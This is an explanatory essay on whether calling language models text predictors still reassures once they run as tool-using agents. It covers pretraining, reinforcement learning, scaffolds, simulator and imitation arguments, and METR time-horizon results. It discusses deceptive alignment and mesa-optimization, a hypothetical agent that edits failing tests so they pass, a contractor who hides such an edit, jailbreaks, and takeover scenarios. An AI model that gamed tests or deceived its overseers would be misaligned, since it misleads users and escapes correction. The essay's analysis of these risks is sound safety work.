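# Does "it only predicts text" still reassure once language models act as agents?

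## What is a text predictor, and what is built on top of it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Developers first train the networks on an enormous collection of documents, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In recent years, developers have also connected them to ordinary programs that let them search the web, edit files and run software. A common view is that a system that learned to predict text has no goals of its own, and therefore does not pose the dangers of a system that pursues goals. This "predictor argument" is based only on the first stage of training. How far it applies to a given system depends on how much of that system is still a text predictor.

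### Learning to predict

Before training starts, a program cuts every document into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. In pretraining, the first training phase, the network receives the beginning of a document and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this at every position in every document.

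The loss is the quantity that training pushes down. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for a text of N tokens comes to this:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the actual next token. Suppose the network gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three tokens that came next. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, about 1.03. A token given a probability of 1 would add nothing to the loss, while one given a probability close to zero adds a lot, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

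*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) notes that a network able to represent any function would minimize the loss by matching the frequencies in its training data. If a phrase continues with "bug" seven times in ten and with "test" three times in ten, the ideal prediction is 70% and 30%. The loss does not measure whether the text is true or whether anyone would want it. It also does not distinguish important words from trivial ones, a limitation that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3.

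A lookup table of frequencies would fail on almost any long passage, because most long passages occur only once. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which covered less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. To predict unfamiliar text well, a network has to learn regularities that lie behind the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that sets the problem 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Continuing it correctly takes some grasp of long multiplication. The "only" in "it only predicts text" therefore describes the task, and we can infer little from it about how much a network may have learned in order to do that task.

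A program generates text by running the predictor repeatedly. It gives the network some opening text, the prompt, then draws one token at random in proportion to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and feeds the longer text back in. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) treats pretraining and generation as two uses of the same probability model with different inputs. The earlier tokens always come from a real document during pretraining, but during generation more and more of them are the model's own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the text the model continues.

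Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can also produce a good text on one run and a bad one on the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured this with Codex, a GPT model that they had trained further on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 small programming problems with one attempt at each, and produced at least one correct solution for 70.2% of them with a hundred attempts at each. It also did not reliably stop after the function that the prompt asked for. It would go on to write more functions, so the researchers' program cut the text off at markers such as the first line of a new definition.

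A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. To get a base model to do a task, a user has to write a document whose natural continuation is the completed task. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 correct grammar by listing a few pairs of sentences labelled "Poor English input" and "Good English output", then adding a poor sentence without its correction. The document's format can matter a good deal. On one of their tests, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right when given only the passage and 86.4% when the prompt began with several fill-in-the-blank examples, which showed that exactly one word should follow.

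### What developers add

In 2020, Brown and colleagues thought the whole approach was limited by having to turn every task into a prediction problem. They suggested that useful language systems might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions", and listed reinforcement learning among the ways forward. Developers have since trained the models further and built more software around them.

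Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as a family of methods for modifying a next-token predictor for useful tasks. Developers commonly use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model's parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer.

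Outcome-based reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that matters most here. The model writes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores the final result, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. McGoldrick's blog post *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining, where a token becomes more likely because it appeared in a document.

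A scaffold, also called a harness, is an ordinary program around the model that feeds it inputs, carries out its tool calls, stores its notes and runs it again. A tool call is output in an agreed format requesting an operation, such as running a command.

The scaffold runs an agent loop. The model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's current coding agent, where it repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

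### What counts as goal-directed

The predictor argument depends on what "goals" means, and researchers have no agreed definition. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a rough definition of agency, which they treat as nearly the same thing as goal-directed behaviour. Under their definition, an agent prefers some future states of the world to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to bring about the states it prefers.

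Two of those three conditions concern a system's internal workings, which are hard to inspect. Other definitions rely on behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a formal one, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it is optimising some goal predicts its choices well. For example, a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze seems interested in it, unlike one that wanders at random. The paper also argues that ambiguities in the concept are hard to remove, since much depends on which goal and which surroundings an observer has in mind. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses an even simpler definition, in which a goal is a set of states of the world and a time by which the agent should reach one of them. Following instructions counts as pursuing a goal under this definition.

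On such a definition, a system can be goal-directed even if a person gave it the goal and it does not want anything the way a person does.

For practical purposes, a system is goal-directed when it chooses actions for their expected results and changes them when circumstances change, so that it still reaches the same end. We can test a mouse in a maze for this by blocking the corridor that leads to the cheese and seeing whether the mouse finds another way round. The test is easy to run and doesn't measure consciousness. Its weakness is that the results come in degrees, and a system may pass in a familiar maze and fail in a new one.

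### A program whose tests fail

Take a small program that works out the total of an order in an online shop. It comes with twelve tests, automatic checks that run the program on a made-up order and compare the total with the right one. Ten pass. Two fail, both for orders with a discount code, because the program subtracts the discount twice. The owner wants it fixed. (There are two ways to get all twelve tests to pass. One is to remove the extra subtraction. The other is to edit the two tests so that they expect the wrong total.)

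What a language model does with this depends on how its developers trained it and how the owner uses it. Four systems each illustrate one combination of training and use: GPT-3 (2020), the Auto-GPT program (2023), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI (2026).

| | Single reply | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Text prediction, with at most light tuning** | GPT-3: continues the pasted file and error report with likely text | Auto-GPT: predicts a next step, receives the result, predicts another |
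| **Outcome-based reinforcement learning** | DeepSeek-R1: works through the problem at length and gives one answer | Codex CLI: reads, edits and reruns the tests until the model reports back |

Given a file and an error report, GPT-3 has only that text to go on. A corrected program is a plausible continuation, but so is a second error report or a complaint from somebody with the same problem. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved none of their 164 programming problems. They also trained a relative of Codex to write descriptions of code, and its output included "I just found this function online", the kind of comment people write next to code.

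Another result from Chen and colleagues closely resembles the shop program. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of writing, even when instructed to write correct code. The gap grew with model size. They attribute this to the model's training, which leads it to produce code as similar as possible to its training data, where buggy files tend to stay buggy. A system trying to write working code would have behaved differently, so the result supports the idea that a predictor lacks that goal. The predictor also failed its user, which they classed as misalignment.

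Auto-GPT put a model of roughly this sort into a loop. The project's own description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, presents an experimental program that chains together GPT-4's "thoughts" to achieve whatever goal the user sets. By June 2023 it belonged to a new class of "autonomous AI agents", according to SiliconANGLE's *How Auto-GPT will revolutionize AI chatbots as we know them* (2023). The shop owner would type in the goal of getting the tests to pass. The scaffold would repeat that goal to the model, carry out the step the model wrote, and paste in the result. If the first edit left one test failing, the model would next continue a text that recorded the failure, and a likely continuation of such a text is another attempt. The fit with the top row is loose because OpenAI had already tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on people's ratings of their replies, training that GPT-3 had not received.

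The lower row begins with a model that answers once, after training on results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 model. DeepSeek took a base model, skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate chosen answers, and used fixed rules to reward attempts for a correct result and a correct format. For code, the check could be running it. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a grader that reads the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the known one. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added more training stages for the full R1. Given the shop program, such a model can trace an order through the code, notice the second subtraction and write a repaired version. Used this way, it cannot run the tests to find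 out whether the repair works.

Codex CLI, a 2026 agent that shares its name with OpenAI's 2021 model but is a different thing, can run the tests. The model behind it, which OpenAI has trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, requests a command that runs the twelve tests, receives the two failures, requests the file, edits it and runs the tests again. Bolin writes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that the main output is often the changed code on the user's machine rather than the closing message. The loop stops when the model makes no more tool calls. That basic rule doesn't check whether the tests pass or how the model got them to pass.

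At the lowest level, the network in all four cases gives probabilities for the next token, and a program draws one. McGoldrick compares this with two chess programs that each output one move at a time. One was trained on grandmasters' games and gives the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other, an idealised engine, has searched every possible game and gives the move most likely to win. Their output has the same form, but "next-move predictor" describes the first program much better than the second.

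"It only predicts text" is loose in the same way. It accurately describes the form of the output for both GPT-3 and Codex CLI. It describes what training rewarded only for systems in the upper row, at most, and it describes everything the system does only when GPT-3 is completing a page. The people who take comfort from it in 2026 are mostly talking about assistants and agents that developers have trained on results and connected to tools.

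## Why would "it only predicts text" be reassuring?

"It only predicts text" can stand for at least three arguments, which rely on different facts about language models. People often switch between them in conversation. Writing out the premises makes each argument easier to judge.

The no-stake argument concerns what pretraining rewards:

1. Pretraining scores each prediction against a token that already stands in a document.
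2. Nothing the network outputs during pretraining changes those documents, or anything else that could affect its score.
3. Training gives a system goals about the world only when the state of the world affects its score.
4. Pretraining therefore gives the network no goals about the world.

The imitation argument concerns who wrote the documents:

1. Pretraining pushes the network towards text that nobody could tell from human writing.
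2. Humans have limited abilities, and nearly all of them would refuse to do something catastrophic.
3. A network that imitates humans well therefore shares their limits and their restraint.

The weakness argument concerns ability:

1. A network trained on text learns only which words tend to follow which.
2. Planning and carrying out serious harm takes more than that.
3. The network is therefore too weak to be dangerous, whatever its goals.

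### The argument from weakness

The weakness argument doesn't depend on a system's goals, so it would apply just as well to a weak system with hostile goals. People who make it often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. But that paper warned about harms, such as biased and misleading text, that don't require a clever model.

Results from 2026 show that this argument no longer offers reassurance about the systems in use. Systems built on language models now solve research-level mathematics problems and find exploitable flaws in software, whether or not they "really" understand anything. Developers have trained these systems well beyond the base-model stage, so the results don't settle how far prediction alone could go.

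A simple training task also doesn't necessarily produce a simple system. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares next-token training with predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself to predict better. The essay treats the analogy as close but inexact. If the theory is even roughly right, learning by prediction has produced at least one very capable system, the brain.

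### Goals in the characters

The no-stake argument is central to the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. On this view, a base model is a simulator that can produce many characters and scenes in its text, called "simulacra". A character can have goals even though the simulator has none of its own.

Janus compared the network to a law of physics. The same laws govern a burglar and the guard who chases him, and they don't favour either one. Likewise, a base model given a story about them will write what each does next.

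*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023), a short academic treatment of the view, gives the example of a hero in a story. Heroes usually meet enemies, so a model predicts better by adding one, even though this is bad for the hero. The paper also repeats janus's hypothesis that a model trained on prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill in pursuing them. Plenty of what a model simulates has no goal, such as a tranquil forest with sunlight and moss. But when asked for a speech in favour of recycling, it writes as somebody trying to persuade an audience.

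Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that people write to achieve something, and that what they write next depends on what they believe and want. A network that can work out a writer's beliefs and aims from the opening of a document will predict the rest better, which is why learning to predict text would produce this ability.

Andreas tried this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, without labels showing who wrote each one.

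The articles it then generated mostly kept to one author's outlook: 31% fitted the first group's beliefs, 33% the second group's, and the other 36% only the authors who believed everything. By the fifth token of an article, a simple statistical model could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also steer the network. When he set its starting state to the average for the first group's articles, it produced that group's statements 89% of the time.

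The authors in this toy example have beliefs but hardly any aims. Andreas also describes an experiment on real text, in which Alec Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network still tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted a simplified good-or-bad rating with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at one extreme or the other made the generated reviews favourable or hostile.

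Liking a pair of trousers is much simpler than having a plan. Andreas's examples of planning come from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, rather than from a pure predictor. In one of them, Syd has eaten Lou's lunch and wants to hide the fact, and the model continues the story with Syd refilling the lunchbox from a vending machine. The evidence that a pure predictor models the aims of a text's author is therefore good for simple aims and weaker for complicated ones, at least in models of that period.

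None of this gives the network a stake in the outcome. Andreas says that his encyclopedia model as a whole is not an agent, since it cannot keep to one set of beliefs from one article to the next. But a base model can write goal-directed text whenever the prompt calls for it, and it is equally suited to honest and dishonest goals. For the shop program with two failing tests, a likely continuation of a careful engineer's work log is another attempt at a repair, but if the log belongs to a contractor who means to edit the tests and hide it, a likely continuation is the contractor's next step in doing so.

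The no-stake argument therefore shows less than people tend to conclude from it. If it works, the network isn't pushing for any outcome, but that doesn't settle what happens when somebody acts on the text. Text can also have effects just by being read. In 2022 Google put an engineer on leave after he said that one of its chatbots had become sentient, and Bereska and Gavves cite the case as a sign that a simulated character might have effects outside its simulation.

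The premise most open to doubt is that training produces goals about the world only where the world affects the score. This is a reasonable expectation about what training encourages, but it isn't proven. A network might learn to predict well through an internal process that has its own goal, which researchers call mesa-optimization. Bereska and Gavves list this among the ways a predictor could accidentally give rise to agents.

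### How much human restraint carries over

Cohen and Hutter defend the imitation argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who had such control would let humanity die out. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell from one. Training on human behaviour strongly discourages such differences. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from an advanced imitator needs a careful argument for every step.

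They then answer six such arguments. In most of them, some part of the network has its own goal and takes over the rest. One, which they trace to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, starts from the fact that good prediction can require choices about what to compute. Whatever makes these choices has the goal of predicting accurately, and it might find that controlling the world's resources would help.

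Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the network has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. A picture of the world that includes only this calculation explains all its past experience, and is simpler than one in which its choices affect the physical world through a particular computer on Earth. An agent that learns the simpler picture has no reason to try to influence anything outside the calculation.

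A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A hidden agent in the network imitates humans during training only to protect its own parameters from adjustment, then pursues its real goal after release. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 examples involve reinforcement learning, not imitation, and they doubt that the deception would work in an imitator. They argue that some part of the network must do the imitating, while the hidden agent only approves the result. A component that always output "yes" would do as well, so training would tend to gradually remove the agent and put its parameters to better use. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

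Another of the six is about fiction. A model might continue a story in which a superintelligent machine conquers the world, and carry out the conquest as it writes. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author the model imitates doesn't know how to conquer the world, so the story would describe a conquest without including a working plan for one, even if the words went straight to a terminal connected to the internet.

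Yudkowsky had argued that a system able to simulate people reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept that it might, but they argue that a plan to manufacture computers by sending emails produces no computers unless something sends the emails.

This argument is only about extinction, so a text predictor could still do harm. People commit fraud, write malicious software and lie to each other, and a faithful imitator could produce the text for any of these. It would also copy people's mistakes, as Codex did when given buggy prompts. A base model inherits something closer to the patterns in its training documents than to the conscience of a typical person.

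*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a reason to think that decent habits do carry over. When people write a certain word in a certain context, pretraining directly trains the model to write that word there. Humans imitate other people because they want to, consciously or not, and are more likely to take up skateboarding after seeing someone they admire do it than after seeing someone they despise. A base model copies without such a motive. Kind writing usually isn't a cover for a plan to betray the reader, so a model's copy of it usually won't be one either.

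Byrnes adds the caveats that a lot of the training text is fiction or raw data, and that models don't always extend human behaviour to new situations as a human would. His examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and the death threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Both examples are weak evidence about pure predictors because they involve chatbots that developers had trained beyond the base-model stage.

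### Can a predictor outgrow its sources?

The imitation argument also assumes that a model trained on human text will share human limits, which is harder to defend than assuming it will share human restraint. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The author only had to choose the primes and multiply them. To predict the primes after seeing the product, a network would have to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, scientists learn the results they report in a paper by running the experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate them.

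Yudkowsky didn't claim that existing models could do these things. He said that GPT obviously wouldn't factor large numbers, and that GPT-4 was still not as smart as a human in many ways. He explained in a reply to critics that he was disputing the idea that a model trained on human text cannot become smarter than the text. janus had similarly written that a sufficiently good predictor would be more formidable than anyone it predicted.

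Yudkowsky went further at the end of the post, where he called the training task "harder than being an actual human". Several readers objected, and one commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the comparison a type error. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and perfectly predicting what reaches the retina would be about as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. The two tasks can be compared only after specifying how well each must be done, and which one is harder then depends on the thresholds chosen. Yudkowsky agreed that the prediction task isn't harder in principle when both are done perfectly, and said he had not meant that it was.

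Other commenters doubted that the point mattered in practice. A loss function can reward superhuman prediction even if no real network, with its limited size and data, ever achieves it. That seems right, so the argument shows that the loss function doesn't limit models to human-level prediction, but it doesn't show that any model will exceed that level.

The objection most relevant to danger came from a commenter who granted the superhuman ability but argued that the network would still use it to predict text. Text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, he argued, because none of the sources being predicted would have written it. Another commenter replied that this assumes training produced what its designers intended. The first agreed that this wasn't guaranteed, and said he had claimed only that a problem wasn't obvious.

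Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows you so well that she can predict your mistakes, and who makes them when she plays you. She is less error-prone than you are, but she still speaks your lines. Similarly, a network could have more than human ability and still write like the person it is predicting. Cohen and Hutter's basic imitation argument needs only human-like output, so Yudkowsky's analogy leaves it largely intact for ordinary prompts.

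The reassurance is weaker for text whose content didn't originate in a human mind, such as experimental results. Given the methods section of an experiment that nobody has run, a strong enough predictor might write down the correct results. The comparison to a novelist, who can write about conquering the world but can't do it, is reassuring only when the prompt calls for text a novelist would write.

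Some people have also found it reassuring that errors accumulate in long outputs. One commenter summarised the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that each token a model generates takes its input a little further from the human text it learned from. A model writing chess analysis may say that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, a mistake that chess books don't make, and then build on that error until the moves are nonsense. The commenter reasoned that if models can't keep going without people to correct them, nobody needs to fear one that does a thousand years of science unsupervised in a week. Another commenter asked whether contact with the outside world could provide the correction instead of people.

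### From the predictor to the product

Everything so far is about base models. The predictor argument extends to ChatGPT or Codex CLI only if the deployed system is the pretrained predictor, a premise people rarely state.

Even if pretraining gives the network no goals, the product has none only if nothing after pretraining supplied any. The argument that a good imitator shares our restraint applies to a product only if its developers kept training it to resemble people and didn't start rewarding something else. A scaffold creates a separate problem because it can send the emails that a simulated planner only writes.

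The people who developed these arguments mostly didn't rely on the premise. Janus defined simulators as models trained to predict a "self-supervised" dataset, where the text itself supplies the right answers. Bereska and Gavves wrote that agents might also arise "deliberately through fine-tuning with reinforcement learning". In a footnote, they didn't count GPT-4 as a GPT in their sense, because OpenAI had trained it on further objectives.

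Cohen and Hutter draw the sharpest distinction between imitators and long-term planners, such as reinforcement learning agents, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They think running a sufficiently competent planner of this kind could plausibly lead to extinction, and they want regulators to restrict such planners but not imitators. Someone who cites their paper to show that a modern coding agent is safe is applying its claims about imitators to a system that may be a planner.

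In 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that what a model trained only to predict human text could do was an "academic" question, because developers were by then using so many other kinds of training.

A defender can make the weaker claim that later training changes the predictor so little that it remains safe. This is a more serious position, and whether it holds depends on the amount and kind of training. Byrnes has some sympathy with it for the models of mid-2025, and roughly estimated that 99% of their competence came from imitating humans. He also warned that this might stop being true if developers scaled up reinforcement learning on results, and he expects that if a language model became superintelligent, far less of its competence would come from imitation.

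## What does a tool-using loop add to a predictor?

A developer can turn a text predictor into an agent without further training by building a scaffold around it. The network's parameters stay the same, so any change in what the system can do must come from what the scaffold feeds into the network and does with its output.

### The loop, turn by turn

Most agents run some version of this algorithm:

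1. Read the history. At first, this contains the user's goal, some instructions and a list of tools.
2. Sample an action. The model receives the history and generates tokens until it has written a tool call or a message to the user.
3. Execute the action, if it is a tool call.
4. Append the action and the observation (whatever the tool returned) to the history.
5. Apply a stopping test. If it doesn't pass, go back to step 1.

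In symbols, steps 2 and 4 are:

aₜ ~ π(a | hₜ) and hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at turn t, aₜ is the action and oₜ is the observation. The policy π is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In these agents, the policy is the language model. The scaffold, rather than the model, supplies the observation by running the command.

Scaffolds stop the loop under different conditions. Codex CLI stops when the model makes no more tool calls. A scaffold can also stop at a limit on turns or spending, or run a separate check on whether the task is complete.

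Take the shop program again, which subtracts a discount twice. On a £100 order with £10 off, the right total is £90 and the program returns £80. An agent's run might go like this:

| Turn | What the model writes | What the scaffold adds to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to run the twelve tests | Ten pass and two fail; one expected £90 and got £80 |
| 2 | A command to print the source file | The code, with a subtraction in two places |
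| 3 | An edit that deletes both subtractions, and a command to rerun the tests | Ten pass and two fail; one expected £90 and got £100 |
| 4 | An edit that restores one subtraction, and a command to rerun the tests | Twelve pass |
| 5 | A message describing the repair, with no tool call | Nothing, and the loop stops |

The model makes a mistake at turn 3. If it had answered only once, the owner would have received a program that ignores discounts. But the history at turn 4 includes the £100 total, and a likely continuation of a repair log containing that total puts one subtraction back. The network is still assigning probabilities to the next token, but its input now includes a fact about the program that neither the model nor the owner had written down.

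This run is goal-directed under the working definition from the first section, because the system changed its actions when its first approach failed and still reached the same end. Whether the goal belongs to the network or to the loop is a separate question. The loop would also have stopped if the model had edited the two tests at turn 3 and then reported success.

### What each part supplies

The prompt contains the goal. The scaffold includes the prompt in every input, so each new prediction continues a text that contains the goal.

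Notes give the model memory. Running a model doesn't change its parameters, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the scaffold saves it. Joon Sung Park and colleagues used notes this way in Smallville, a simulated town they built in 2023. Each resident was a scaffold around GPT-3.5 with a written backstory. The scaffold recorded everything the resident observed, had the model score each memory for importance, and fed the relevant ones back in when the model planned the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

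Tools let a model act through its text, for example by sending an email it has written. They also get around limits on what the network can work out by itself. Cotton-Barratt (2023) notes in *On the future of language models* that a network does only a limited amount of new computation for each token. He gives the example of finding the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one, which even a very strong text predictor would probably get wrong. With a tool, the model only has to write a line of code to do the division.

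The stopping test makes the system persistent. A base model has no tendency to return to a task after its output ends, but the scaffold keeps calling it until the test passes. Persistence was central to how people described agents when they became popular. A tweet from April 2023, reprinted in *Constructing agent AIs natural language* (2023), defined an agent as a system that "runs in a loop until the task is solved".

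A loop that can call further copies of the model can divide up a task. One copy can write a plan and others can each carry out a stage of it, and they can work at the same time. The loop can also use different models. SwiftSage, a 2023 system, gave simple decisions to a small model and kept a larger, more expensive one for the hard ones.

Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers*, compares a scaffolded language model to an ordinary computer. The model is the processor, the prompt is the working memory, the stored notes are the disk, the tools are the drivers that operate a printer or a screen, and the scaffold is the program. By his estimate, GPT-4's prompt of about 8,000 tokens made it comparable to the Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s.

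The comparison matters for the predictor argument because knowing what a processor does at each step is little help in predicting what the computer will do. The same processor can run a payroll or a virus. Cotton-Barratt also points out that a scaffold could in principle reproduce any old-fashioned AI program by having the model carry out the program's steps one at a time. He calls this wildly impractical and offers it only to show that the model's limits set no natural ceiling on what the system can do.

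### Why feedback matters

A tool-using loop lets a model correct its errors using the results of its actions, which it can't do in a single prediction because there are no results yet. This makes a large difference even when the network is the same.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. Without any checks, the chance of success is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times:

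0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Now suppose the scaffold detects every failure and allows up to three attempts at each step. A step then fails only if all three attempts do, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001:

(1 − 0.1³)²⁰ = 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

The task now succeeds 98% of the time instead of 12%. It takes only about 22 step attempts on average, instead of 20, because most steps succeed the first time.

The calculation assumes that errors are detectable, reversible and independent of each other. Relaxing each assumption in turn shows how much depends on it:

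| Conditions for the 20 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step, no checks | 12% |
| Three attempts, every error detected | 98% |
| Three attempts, but one of the 20 steps allows only one | 88% |
| Three attempts, but the check misses half of all errors | 34% |
| Three attempts, but a model that fails a step once always fails it | 12% |

A single irreversible step, such as sending a payment, lowers the chance of success by about ten percentage points. An unreliable check lowers it far more, because the loop continues from a wrong result as though it were right. Repetition doesn't help when the model keeps making the same error.

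Writing software fits these assumptions unusually well. Tests detect many errors, developers keep old versions of every file, and each new error message changes the prompt, so the next attempt is less likely to repeat the last one. Negotiating a contract fits them much less well, because a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks and nobody can unsend an offer.

Tool feedback partly answers the argument that errors must accumulate in long outputs. They do accumulate when a model reads only its own text, but sufficiently clear feedback from the outside world can correct them. However, the loop corrects only towards what the check measures. If the check is that twelve tests pass, the model can keep trying until it either repairs the code or finds a way to edit the tests.

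### Why the agents of 2023 mostly failed

The tool-using loop was developed before models could make good use of it. In October 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues described ReAct, a method in which a language model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and receives the result. The method needed only a prompt with a few worked examples. Auto-GPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, appeared in the spring of 2023 and added a stored list of tasks, so that anyone could type a goal and leave the loop running.

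*What is scaffolding*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that some people expected better scaffolds to rapidly improve what language models could do, perhaps even leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that this had not happened.

Millidge's essay, written in the first weeks of the excitement, already contained a good explanation. An ordinary processor gives the same correct result every time, so programmers can build long chains of operations on it. A language model is much less dependable. It may summarise a document well on one run and poorly on the next, and there is no single right summary to check against. An agent with a short prompt has to summarise its own history to keep going, so a bad summary becomes the memory it uses to plan its next step. Millidge thought that long chains would need more reliable models and heavy error correction, and Auto-GPT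 had very little of either.

How many steps an agent can complete depends heavily on how reliable it is at each one. An agent that can't catch its errors and gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing about seven steps. At 99% it's 69 steps, and at 99.9% it's 693. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent complete about ten times as many steps with the same scaffold.

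Voyager, another agent from 2023, did better. It played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs and saving them for later use. Like software, a game suits a loop because it gives feedback on whether an action worked, and because a failed attempt usually does little harm.

Agents remained weak at long chains of actions for some time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step. It added that they couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

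### How long a task agents can complete

METR's main measure is the time horizon. Testers give agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and time human experts on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself runs.

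METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-4's short horizon largely explains Auto-GPT's record, since users were setting goals that would take a person days, on a model that was as likely as not to fail at a job that would take a person four minutes. By May 2026, METR had given an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", or about two working days, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

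Growth has also sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that it rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing.

The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that results depend increasingly on analysis choices as agents come close to solving all the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that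 tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at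 scoring philosophical arguments.

This is roughly what we would expect from feedback, but training could also explain it. A loop can correct itself on tasks that a program can check, and those are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train a model by rewarding results.

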